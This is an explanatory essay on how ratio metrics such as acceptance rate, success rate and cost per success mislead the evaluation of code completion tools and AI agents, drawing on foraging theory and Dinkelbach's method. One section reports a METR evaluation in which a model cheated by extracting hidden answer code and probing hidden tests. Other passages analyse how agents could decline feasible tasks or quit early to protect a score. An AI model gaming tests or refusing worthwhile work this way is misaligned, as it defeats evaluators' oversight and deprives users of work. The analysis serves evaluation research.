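In early 2022 GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 people trying its code completion tool, Copilot. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) matched 2,047 replies to about four weeks of usage records. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". The researchers, who worked at GitHub, averaged the ratings and correlated them with dozens of usage measures. An "opportunity" in the table is a moment the software flagged as possibly appropriate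 for a suggestion. Copilot showed a suggestion at about one in seven opportunities.

| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted per suggestion shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Accepted per opportunity | 0.22 |
| Accepted per hour | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Suggestions shown per hour | 0.11 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

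Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with users' productivity ratings, but at 0.24 it explains only about 6% of the variation in them. Acceptances per opportunity correlated almost as strongly, and a tool can't raise that measure by withholding suggestions. However, adding acceptance rate to a prediction based on acceptances per opportunity improved it, while doing the reverse did not. Among users with similar acceptance rates, those who saw more suggestions per hour reported slightly higher productivity, so the rate also misses some of what matters to users.

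The bigger problem is that the study compared different people using the same tool. Those who accepted more of Copilot's suggestions felt more productive, perhaps because their work suited it. This doesn't show that a given person would feel more productive if Copilot hid its less promising suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model and warn that it is less valid when a tool's operating settings change a lot. They also acknowledge that feeling productive differs from being productive.

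### When a suggestion is worth showing

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, work out the break-even probability from the programmer's time. In simplified form, showing a suggestion saves time on average when

chance of acceptance > (time reading + time waiting) / (time to write the code − time to edit the suggestion)

Suppose suggestions appear without delay, and a programmer needs 2 seconds to read one, 2 seconds to fix it after accepting it, and 12 seconds to write the code unaided. An accepted suggestion saves 8 seconds and a rejected one wastes 2, so the error penalty L is 2/8, or 0.25. Showing a suggestion therefore saves time on average if its chance of acceptance is above a threshold of 2/10, or 20%. A suggestion with a 30% chance would save 1 second on average, but showing it would lower the acceptance rate of a tool that averages 40%.

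The researchers couldn't apply this formula directly, because their best model explained only 13% of the variation in reading time. Instead, they trained a model to predict acceptance and hid suggestions that scored below a fixed threshold. Their data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft, GitHub's owner, who saw about 169,000 Copilot suggestions in two weeks. They tested the filter on past records at several settings. The table shows results for two of these settings, per 100 suggestions that Copilot originally showed. The counts and net scores are calculated from the published shares.

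| Filter | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate | Net score (L = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 22.5% | 3.1 |
| Mild | 74.7 | 21.2 | 53.5 | 28.3% | 7.8 |
| Strong | 47.1 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 38.0% | 10.6 |

For the strong filter, Mozannar and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers had accepted 22.5. The filter hides 52.9 of the 100, including 4.6 that programmers had accepted (8.7% of those hidden). The paper's formula mistakenly reduces the 22.5 acceptances by 4.6%, instead of subtracting 4.6, which is about a fifth of them. The corrected rate is 38%.

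The strong filter loses a fifth of the acceptances but also avoids 48 rejections. It is better than no filter if the harm from a rejected suggestion is at least about a tenth of the benefit from an accepted one. Here, hiding more suggestions improves both the ratio and the net score, but hiding suggestions with a 25% or 30% chance of acceptance would improve only the ratio.

Mozannar and colleagues warn about this, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. They add that a filter trained on too little data from some kind of work could hide useful suggestions, and that even a rejected suggestion may have helped. They propose letting programmers reveal a wrongly hidden suggestion with a keyboard shortcut.

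A filter also has no information about what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study, 21 programmers labeled what they were doing at the time of each suggestion, such as thinking about their code or checking a suggestion. A model given these labels predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy, compared with 62% for one without them. Some of the suggestions a filter hides may therefore be good code offered at a bad time.

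### Cursor's 25% threshold

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trained Tab by reinforcement learning, with users' reactions as the reward. In the post's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

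0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25%, the threshold given in the post. The example is a net score with L = 1/3 on a different scale.

Jain writes that Cursor tries to keep its acceptance rate high, but the reward in the example isn't a ratio, so the threshold stays at 25% however often users accept Tab's other suggestions. The actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and on Tab's ability to jump to other places in the code.

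Cursor collects reactions by releasing new versions to users throughout the day, with 1.5 to 2 hours between training steps. Users can react only to suggestions they see, so a model that had stopped making suggestions would have no reactions to train on, as in the collapse that Che and colleagues produced.

Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Neither figure alone shows an improvement, but together they allow a rough check. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

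Cursor didn't publish the starting rate. If it was 30%, the results per 100 of the old model's suggestions would be:

| Model | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 |
| New | 79 | 30.3 | 48.7 | 10.6 |

That would be a real improvement, provided the accepted suggestions were as long and as useful as before. If the acceptance rate had risen by only 10%, the same cut in suggestions would have reduced the number of accepted suggestions by about 13%. Whether that was a gain would depend on how much harm a rejected suggestion does.

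Copilot seems to have used a lower threshold. Jain cites the programmer Parth Thakkar, who found in 2022 that Copilot skipped a suggestion when a small model scored it below 15%. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the penalty for a rejection was about 0.18 times the reward for an acceptance, compared with 0.33 in Cursor's example. A suggestion with a 20% chance of acceptance would then appear in Copilot but not under Cursor's example. Choosing between the two thresholds would require knowing how much an interruption harms a programmer's work.

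### A higher rate and less completed code

JetBrains, which makes code editors, uses two small models to control its completion tool. A trigger model determines whether the tool requests a completion, and a filter model can hide the completion once it exists. For each randomized test on the company's users, *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports the relative change in both the acceptance rate and the share of all code that came from completions.

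| Model and language | Users | Acceptance rate | Share of code completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, Java | 278 | +46.5% | −9.6% |
| Filter, Python | 205 | +32.9% | −14.0% |
| Filter, Kotlin | 157 | +47.6% | −13.9% |
| Trigger, Kotlin | 3,511 | +2.7% | −2.4% |

Acceptance rate rose and completed code fell in all four tests. The fall was statistically significant in the trigger test but not in the three filter tests, because they were small. An evaluator who looked only at acceptance rate would see the filter as a large success and miss the fall in completed code.

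The filter may still have been worthwhile. Assume that the acceptance rate in Java started at 30%, close to the company's usual figure, and that accepted suggestions stayed the same length. Then, for every 100 suggestions shown before the filter, programmers accepted about three fewer and rejected about 35 fewer with it. This saved them time overall if a rejection wastes more than about one-twelfth of the time an acceptance saves. The trigger model also reduced the number of completions the company had to generate by 13.8%.

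De Moor and colleagues argue that the filter probably improves users' view of the tool, citing a correlation found by Ziegler and colleagues. But that correlation didn't come from hiding suggestions, and JetBrains didn't report asking users in these tests what they thought of the tool.

Once a filter is running, its developers also stop learning about the suggestions it hides. JetBrains has to switch off its existing models to collect unbiased data for new ones. Switching them off is like forcing a chatbot to answer the questions it declined.

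### Shorter suggestions, more acceptances

A completion tool can also raise its acceptance rate by making each suggestion smaller. Ziegler and colleagues describe a tool that cuts every suggestion in half and shows the second half after the programmer accepts the first. Suppose programmers used to accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If they accept both halves of the same 30 and still reject the other 70, the tool has 60 acceptances out of 130 suggestions. Its acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46%, although it contributes the same code.

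A net score that counts suggestions has the same weakness, because acceptances double while rejections stay at 70. The score has to weight each acceptance by how much it contributes, which may be why Cursor's actual reward depends on size.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict acceptance would favor short suggestions. They took 164 Python problems with known solutions and had the model score every possible opening of each solution, from the first token (a word or part of a word) to the complete code. When the prompt included a line or more of the solution, the highest-scoring opening ended within the first fifth of the remaining code on over 60 problems. On at least 40, it was the first token alone. The preference didn't appear when the prompt contained only a description of the task. It may also partly reflect the training data, because Copilot may have tended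 to show short suggestions.

GitHub later reported this problem in its own product. According to *The road to better completions* (2025), the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". It now also tracks how many accepted characters stay in the code. GitHub claims that its new completion model has 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

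These figures are more informative than acceptance rate alone, but they don't quite give a total. The post doesn't specify whether the 20% is per suggestion or per programmer. If it is per suggestion, a tool could still improve it by showing fewer suggestions. GitHub monitors how often Copilot shows a completion but doesn't report how that changed.

Rewarding length also caused problems. An early model that GitHub trained with reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions with too many comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Comments can pad code in the same way that safe, trivial facts can pad a biography.

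### Counting the code instead

Google has published acceptance rates alongside the share of code that comes from completions. The first two rows below come from *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022), the third from *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024), and the last from *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025). Google employees wrote all three about the company's internal tools.

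| Date and type | Acceptance rate | Share of code characters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022, single-line | 25% | 2.6% |
| July 2022, multi-line | 34% | 0.6% |
| June 2024 | 37% | 50% |
| January 2025 | 38% | 67% |

In 2022, multi-line suggestions had the higher acceptance rate but contributed less than a quarter as much code. In the later figures, the acceptance rate rose by one point while the share rose by 17. At 50%, programmers accepted one character for each one they typed, and at 67% they accepted two. Acceptance rate barely registered a doubling in the tool's contribution. (Google counts a suggestion as shown only if it stays visible for more than 750 milliseconds, so its rates aren't directly comparable with other companies'.)

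The share of code that comes from accepted suggestions is also a ratio, but withholding suggestions doesn't improve it. The share is the number of accepted characters divided by the number of accepted and typed characters, leaving out pasted text. If the tool withholds a completion the programmer would have accepted, the programmer has to type it, so the numerator falls and the denominator stays about the same.

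However, the share gives no weight to rejections, so a tool that maximized it would show a suggestion at every chance, like the manager who pays nothing for the shareholders' capital. Chandra and Tabachnyk write that Google usually balances the value of suggestions against the effort of reviewing them by setting targets for acceptance rate. These targets are the same remedy as a cap on selective risk and have the same limitation.

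*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent public figure, that over 75% of Google's code is "written or drafted by AI". The paper doesn't limit this figure to completions, so the figure doesn't extend the series in the table.

Codeium, a competitor of Copilot, proposed a measure that includes every pause. In an undated company post, Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, recommends accepted characters per opportunity, which is the product of four factors:

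- the share of opportunities at which the tool attempts a suggestion
- the share of attempts that reach the programmer in time
- the acceptance rate
- the number of characters in an accepted suggestion

At Codeium, a model 60% larger than the old one raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points, but it was slower, so fewer suggestions arrived before the programmer moved on. Accepted characters per opportunity fell until the company made the model faster.

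This measure can be gamed, despite Nick's claim that it can't, because it doesn't penalize rejected suggestions and it rewards wordy code. His claim that competitors inflate their acceptance rates by showing fewer suggestions is marketing. The number of opportunities, which is the measure's denominator, isn't perfectly fixed either. When JetBrains's trigger model blocked about 20% of completion requests, the number of completions generated fell by less than 20%, apparently because users changed how they worked and created more opportunities.

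A better total would add up the accepted characters and subtract a fixed number for every suggestion the programmer has to read. Ziegler and colleagues published enough data to calculate this. In about four weeks, the average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, which contained 25,870 characters. If reading a suggestion takes as long as typing eight characters, Copilot saved the equivalent of typing about 10,900 characters, but if it takes as long as typing 14, Copilot saved nothing. Leaving out later corrections favors Copilot in both results, but they also leave out the benefit of code the programmer couldn't easily have written.

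Time is a more direct measure than characters. In 2022, Tabachnyk and Nikolov compared more than 10,000 Google programmers who had the completion tool with a control group. Programmers who saw single-line completions took 6% less time between one build or test and the next, a result significant at the 90% confidence level. Those completions supplied only 2.6% of the code.

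## Agents scored per step or per attempt

A code completion tool can offer a suggestion in a fraction of a second, but an agent may spend hours on one job. It usually can't start another until it finishes, so a good score has to account for its time. Reward per hour is another ratio, but it can be the right thing to maximize when time is scarce. To maximize it, an agent may have to decline useful tasks, as biologists worked out decades ago for foraging animals.

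### Which prey to ignore

In the prey model of foraging theory, a predator searches for food and finds one item at a time. It can attack the item, which takes time to catch and eat, or ignore it and keep searching. *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) lists the model's assumptions. The predator maximizes its long-run average energy intake per unit of time. It can't search while it handles prey, but ignoring an item takes no time. It also knows how much energy each kind of prey provides, how long that kind takes to handle and how often it turns up.

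Suppose a large item provides 10 units of energy and takes one minute to handle, while a small one provides 4 units and takes two minutes. The predator meets one small item per minute of searching. The table gives its average energy intake per minute in two habitats.

| Habitat | Large prey turns up | Eats only large prey | Eats both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | every 5 minutes of searching | 1.67 | 1.88 |
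| Rich | every 2 minutes of searching | 3.33 | 2.57 |

In the rich habitat, a predator finds one large item and two small ones in two minutes of searching. If it eats only the large one, it gets 10 units in three minutes. If it eats all three, it gets 18 units in seven minutes, which is a lower rate.

A predator should eat an item only if its energy per minute of handling is at least the best average rate the predator can achieve. Small prey provides 2 units of energy per minute of handling, so the predator should eat it in the poor habitat and ignore it in the rich one. Even if small prey became ten times as common in the rich habitat, the predator should still ignore it, because eating it would mean spending more of the day gaining energy at a low rate.

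The predator is right to refuse the small prey, although its choice resembles the manager's refusal of the 15% project. Eating small prey would take two minutes away from the search for large prey. The predator also can't shrink the denominator, because minutes of searching count as much as minutes of eating. But the manager's company could raise another $10m at 10% without giving up anything it already had.

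Real animals follow the model loosely. Charnov (1976), in *Optimal foraging*, found that a species of mantid chose its prey as such a model predicts, but he warned that energy might be only one of several reasons. Stephens and John Krebs tabulated 125 studies for a 1986 book and found only 11 clear matches with the exact numbers predicted, although about 64% of the studies weren't meant to test exact numbers. The model also predicts that animals will either always take or always ignore a given kind of prey, but real animals are less consistent. The broader prediction, that animals prefer prey with more energy per minute of handling, has done much better. Stephens reports that even a critic of the theory found support for it in over 75% of the relevant studies.

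The model also fails when time isn't the scarce resource. *Stomach fullness shapes prey choice decisions in crab plovers (Dromas ardeola)* explains that the model suits animals limited by the time they need to find and handle food, and that problems arise when an animal can do both faster than it can digest. Such an animal is limited by the space in its gut. Similarly, dividing an agent's reward by hours is a mistake if the agent is limited by its computing budget or the number of results people can review.

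### Turning a rate into a charge

Dinkelbach's 1967 result shows how the predator's rule relates to residual income. Let N be the total reward from a plan, D the time it takes, and ρ the highest ratio of N to D that any plan can achieve. Every plan has N/D at or below ρ, so N − ρD is zero or negative. It is zero only for a plan that achieves the best ratio. The plan that maximizes the ratio N/D therefore also maximizes the difference

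N − ρD

This is reward minus a penalty for time, with the penalty per unit of time set at the best attainable rate. That rate isn't known in advance, but a simple procedure can find it. Chen, Zheng and Xia (2025), in *Accelerated Dinkelbach Method*, describe the procedure for minimizing a ratio, and it works the same way for maximizing one. It starts with any achievable rate as the penalty, finds the plan with the largest difference, uses that plan's ratio as the next penalty, and repeats until the choice of plan stops changing.

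In the rich habitat, a predator that eats everything gains 2.57 per minute. Subtracting 2.57 for each minute spent on an item leaves a large item worth 7.43 (10 − 2.57) and a small one worth −1.14 (4 − 5.14). The predator should therefore drop small prey, which raises its rate to 3.33. When 3.33 is subtracted per minute instead, small prey is worth even less and large prey is still worth eating, so the choice no longer changes.

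Maximizing ROI and maximizing residual income both maximize profit minus a charge for capital. They differ only in the size of the charge, which is the best attainable return for ROI and the actual cost of capital for residual income. Selective accuracy and the net score differ in the same way. In the earlier example with one task at 99%, maximizing selective accuracy is equivalent to subtracting 0.99 successes per attempt and maximizing the result, while maximizing the net score with L = 1 is equivalent to subtracting 0.5.

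Charging for an agent's time at the best attainable rate is right only if every hour it saves can go to work that pays that rate. Suppose an agent has enough $50-an-hour work to fill all its time and is offered a one-hour job that pays $10. If the company can run only one agent, taking the job loses it $40. If it can start a second copy for $2 an hour, taking the job earns it $8. A software agent is much easier to copy than a predator, so an hour of its time may cost only what it costs to run. The cost is higher if a person has to check each result and has no time to check more.

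### An eight-hour day

An agent might have an eight-hour day, three one-hour tasks worth 10 points each, and more one-hour tasks worth 4 points each than it has time for.

| Plan | Hours worked | Total reward | Reward per active hour | Reward per hour of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the three best tasks | 3 | 30 | 10 | 3.75 |
| Work all day | 8 | 50 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

An agent scored by reward per active hour maximizes its score by stopping after three hours, even though five more hours would earn another 20 points. Counting idle hours removes the problem, because the denominator is then eight hours whether the agent stops or continues.

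Counting idle hours assumes that they have no other use. If the company pays for each hour the agent works, it should subtract that price from the reward. At 1 point an hour, the agent nets 27 points by stopping early and 42 by working all day. At 6 points an hour, it nets 12 and 2, so it should stop early. The two plans break even at 4 points an hour, which is what the extra work earns per hour. Scoring by reward per active hour has the same effect as charging 10 points an hour. That charge would make sense if the agent had more 10-point tasks to do, but it has only three.

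An agent might also stay idle because a better task could arrive. Suppose a task worth 10 points may arrive at any moment and will go to someone else if the agent is busy. If keeping the next hour free gives the agent more than a 40% chance of getting such a task, it should decline the task worth 4 points. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often good tasks arrive to tell whether an idle agent is wasting time.

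Reward per step is a worse measure than reward per hour because steps vary so much in size. In most agent software, a step is one action, such as running a command. An agent that puts ten commands into one script gets ten times the reward per step for the same work. Halving the code suggestions in Ziegler and colleagues' case also changed the size of the unit, but made it smaller. If the score averages only over the steps an agent takes, the agent can also protect a good average by ending its run early.

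### Training an agent on reward per unit of time

In reinforcement learning, the average reward is the long-run reward per unit of time. For systems whose actions take varying lengths of time, *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (2025) defines it as the reward received by a given time divided by that time, over a long run. Time keeps passing while an agent waits, so the agent can't improve this average just by doing nothing.

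Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, apply the idea to agents that write and run programs for training other models. One program may finish in seconds and another in hours. Standard training maximizes total reward as if every action took equally long, so it charges nothing for a slow program. Tian and Yang instead give each program

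score − estimated reward rate × running time

They estimate the rate from the stored results of the earlier programs that score best at the current charge. In a simplified setting, they prove that this approximates Dinkelbach's procedure. With perfect estimates, the charge rises to the best attainable rate in a finite number of updates.

When estimates are imperfect, the guarantee lets the charge fall further below the best rate than above it. If the slowest action takes five times as long as the fastest and each estimate is within a factor of 1.1, the charge can settle up to 10% above the best rate or about 45% below it. A charge that is too low makes the agent accept slow actions, and one that is too high makes it skip worthwhile ones, so the theory allows larger errors toward wasted time than toward over-abstention. The actual errors may be much smaller than these limits.

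Tian and Yang trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with this method and with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both the same time budget. Their method did better by an average of 19.2% on 20 of 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems, and by 85.7% on a task based on NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Fixing the budget was the right way to compare them because neither agent could improve its result by working less.

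Still, a reward rate is an odd goal for this kind of work, because it adds up the scores of every program the agent runs, while a user normally wants one good model. If one program scores 0.70 in one minute and another scores 0.90 in ten, the first has almost eight times the reward rate. Running it ten times would earn a total of 7, but the user would still have a model that scores 0.70. Reward per hour makes sense when the tenth success is worth about as much as the first, as with prey or customer requests. When only the best result counts, the agent should maximize the best score it can reach by the deadline.

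### Staying picky after conditions get worse

Even when a rate is the right goal, someone has to estimate the best attainable rate, and an outdated estimate leads to over-abstention. Garrett and Daw (2020), in *Biased belief updating and suboptimal choice in foraging decisions*, tested this on people with an online version of the prey problem. Participants saw a series of aliens, each worth a small or large number of points and requiring a short or long wait. They could accept an alien and wait for the points, or reject it and see the next one immediately. The best kind of alien was the most common in one block of trials, and the worst kind was the most common in the other.

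Participants should have accepted more of the middling aliens in the poor block than in the rich one, and on average they did, but the size of the difference depended on which block came first. The acceptance rate was about 18 percentage points higher in the poor block among people who started with it, but only 5 or 6 points higher among those who started with the rich block, which is too small a difference to be statistically clear. (These averages are calculated from the published confidence intervals.) The pattern was the same in both experiments, which had 40 and 38 participants.

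The best explanation Garrett and Daw found was that people raised their estimate of the reward rate quickly after good news and lowered it slowly after bad news. Those who moved from the rich block to the poor one kept rejecting aliens worth accepting because they expected better ones.

An agent could make a similar mistake simply because its tasks have changed since training. Tian and Yang's charge applies during training, so the agent learns how much time a task is worth from its training tasks. If good tasks were common in training but are rare in use, the agent may keep skipping middling tasks that are now the best available. A charge that the company sets outside the agent, like a threshold outside a model, would be easier to change.

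### What discarded runs do to a time horizon

A success rate also depends on which attempts are counted in the denominator. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, summarizes an agent's results on software tasks as a 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends greatly on how it counts the runs in which the model cheated.

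| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Discarding the runs makes the estimate about six times as high as counting them as failures, although the agent's behavior is identical. It also removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. This makes the confidence interval so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

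Suppose an agent honestly completes 50 of 100 tasks, honestly fails 20 and cheats on 30. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 71% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes. An evaluator who discards cheating runs is treating them as abstentions. If the agent cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, the remaining tasks are easier, so 71% overstates its ability on the full set.

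Here the evaluator, rather than the agent, would remove the attempts, and there is no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to get its runs discarded. But if developers trained agents on a score that excluded cheating runs, cheating on a hard task would protect an agent's score just as declining it would. METR's standard method prevents this by keeping those runs in the denominator.

Counting the runs as failures can also understate an agent's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The best check is to close the loophole and run the task again, much as evaluators force a model to answer questions it declined. METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art, which makes the estimate of over 270 hours hard to believe.

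### An agent that chooses its own jobs

An agent that can decline tasks controls the denominator of its success rate. Suppose an agent fixes 90% of the software bugs it attempts, and the next bug has a 60% chance of success. A fix is worth $200 to the company, and a failed attempt costs $50 in computing and review, so attempting the bug is worth $100 on average ($120 minus $20). With these values, an attempt is worthwhile on average whenever the chance of success is above 20%, but attempting any bug with less than a 90% chance would lower the agent's expected success rate.

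Agents can also give up halfway, which a model answering a trivia question can't really do. Suppose a company assigns an agent 100 bugs. It fixes 60, gets 10 wrong and hands back 30 after working on them. Its success rate is 86% if the returned bugs are excluded and 60% if they are counted. Excluding them hides the time the agent spent on them and rewards it for quitting as soon as a bug looks difficult. Counting them avoids this, but treats a sensible decision to hand a job to a person as a failure. Subtracting the cost of the agent's time and of the handover from its score is better than either.

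This arithmetic shows the incentive but not how agents respond to it. A fair experiment would give two groups of agents the same queue of jobs and the same permission to decline them. It would tell one group that its score is its success rate, and the other that its score is the total value of its work. The permission has to be identical because Moon found that mentioning abstention changed small models' behavior far more than the stated threshold did. The agents would then have to attempt the jobs they had declined. If the group scored on success rate declined more jobs, and those jobs turned out to be worth doing, the ratio would have caused over-abstention.

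I wouldn't assume that agents scored this way will decline feasible tasks. The four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too many questions even when told the penalty. An agent might likewise attempt too many tasks, especially if its training rewarded it for finishing whatever a user asked.

### Prices for errors, delay and abstention

A net score for agents needs more than one price, because a job can go wrong, take too long or end up back with a person. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put these losses in dollars. For each request, the total cost is the sum of

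- the fee for running the model
- the price of delay, multiplied by the number of seconds the user waits
- the price of an error, if the answer is wrong
- the price of an abstention, if the system declines

The best system is the one with the lowest average cost per request, counting the requests it declines.

The break-even probability follows from the prices. If the fee and the delay are negligible, the system should answer when

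p > 1 − price of abstention / price of error

which is Chow's rule in dollars. If an error costs $333 and declining means paying a doctor $50 to look at the case, the system should answer when it is more than 85% likely to be right. For an agent that works for hours, the cost of the attempt itself also matters. If declining avoids $20 of computing, the threshold rises to 91%.

The price of an error is hard to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson work through an example for medical diagnosis, using a malpractice payout of about $500,000 and the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to a lawsuit. A doctor faces a claim about once every 13.5 years, in which time they assume the doctor makes about 100,000 diagnoses. About one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, which gives about 1,000 errors per claim. Only two-thirds of claims stem from a real error, so there is about one justified lawsuit per 1,500 errors.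 Dividing $500,000 by 1,500 gives a price of about $333 per error.

The same passage also puts the price at about $1,000, three times the result of its own calculation. If the doctor costs $50 and the fee is negligible, that difference moves the threshold from 85% to 95%. More seriously, the calculation includes only payouts, so a patient who suffers from a wrong diagnosis but never sues adds nothing to the price. This fits Zellinger and Thomson's definition of the price as what the deploying organization would pay to avoid an error, but a regulator or a patient would want a much higher figure. Their advice to compare systems over a range of prices helps, because the same system is often best across much of the range.

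They tested the approach on six models from 2024 and 2025, using 500 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much. With no price on delay, the reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, according to the abstract, or $0.20, according to the results section. With delay priced at up to $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10. The main experiments never varied the price of an abstention, so they support using prices to choose a model but don't test whether the method leads to sensible refusals.

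### Dollars per success

Zellinger and Thomson also criticize a rival measure, by Erol and colleagues, that divides a model's cost by its accuracy. By this measure, a model that is right half the time needs two attempts per right answer. Zellinger and Thomson object that a model may keep getting the same question wrong, so paying for more attempts doesn't reliably produce a right answer.

Dinkelbach's result points to a further objection, which is that choosing the model with the lowest cost per right answer amounts to valuing a right answer at only that cost. Suppose a cheap model charges $0.001 per question and gets 50% right, while a better one charges $0.05 and gets 90% right. The cheap model costs $0.002 per right answer and the better one about $0.056, so choosing the cheap model on this basis values a right answer at a fifth of a cent. If an error costs a dollar, the cheap model's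 total cost is about $0.50 per question and the better model's is $0.15. The better model has the lower total cost whenever an error costs more than about 12 cents.

An agent that chooses its jobs can lower its cost per success by declining the expensive ones. Suppose it has been spending $2 per success, and a new job would cost $3 to attempt, with a 75% chance of success. The job would cost $4 per expected success, so taking it would raise the agent's average. If a success is worth $100 to the customer, declining the job forgoes an expected net gain of $72. A company that tracks the cost per resolved customer request gives its agents this incentive.

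### Dollars earned and final net worth

Some benchmarks add up money instead of computing a ratio. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark of freelance software jobs, scores a model by the total payment attached to the jobs it completes. If the model has time for every job, declining a feasible one can lower that total but can't raise it.

However, a failed job and a declined one both earn nothing, so the score rewards guessing, as plain accuracy does. A client who has to find and remove faulty code would want a deduction for failures. If time is limited, the model should instead choose jobs by expected dollars per hour, as the predator does, and may be right to skip some.

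Payment totals can also depend on a few large jobs. If a list has ten jobs at $200 and one at $8,000, a model that completes all the small jobs earns $2,000, while one that completes only the large job earns four times as much. If the second model had only an even chance at the large job, it could as easily have scored zero. The dollar total may still be the right measure for the client who posted the large job, but measuring general ability also requires repeated runs and a count of completed jobs.

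*Vending-Bench* (2025) scores an agent on running a simulated vending machine business. The main score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash, including cash still in the machine, plus the wholesale value of unsold products. Net worth gives the agent credit for profitable sales even when they lower its average profit margin. For example, if a drink costs $1.00 and sells for $2.00, and a snack costs $1.50 and sells for $2.10, the drink's margin is 50% of the sale price and the snack's is 29%. An agent judged on its average margin would stop selling snacks, even though each one sold adds 60 cents to net worth. An agent judged on net worth should drop the snack only if shelf space is scarce, such as when the shelves are full and a drink would sell just as fast in the same space.

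The early results were erratic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, averaging a net worth of $2,217.93 and 1,560 products sold per run over five runs. But it sold nothing in at least one run, and its lowest net worth was $476. These figures are from February 2025, so they illustrate the measure better than they describe today's agents.

The average of five runs with such different results is unreliable, and even a precise average would leave out the risk. Stephens makes the same criticism of the prey model, which treats two foods with the same average yield as equally good, however much their yields vary. In one experiment, well-fed juncos preferred a steady supply of food, while underfed ones preferred a variable one. The owner of one vending machine might likewise prefer an agent that reliably makes $1,500 to one that averages $2,200 but sometimes sells nothing.

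A newer test, *AutoVend* (2026), gives an agent 20 machines, 40,000 in starting cash, a catalog of 1,372 products and 180 simulated days. The agent is instructed to maximize its cash plus the value of its unexpired stock, counted at cost, so buying stock doesn't change the score. Only selling a product for more than it cost raises the score, while rent, labor, a daily fee, fines for selling expired goods, and wasted stock lower it. These charges are for the resources the agent uses, so past profits don't increase how much the next sale must earn to raise the score.

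The rule for unsold stock can overvalue it at the end of the run. A product that would expire the next day still counts at full cost on day 180, so an agent has little reason to avoid overbuying shortly before then. The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. If an agent used $800 of computing to earn an extra $500 in sales, its score would rise while its owner lost $300. An evaluator could fix this by subtracting the computing bill from net assets.
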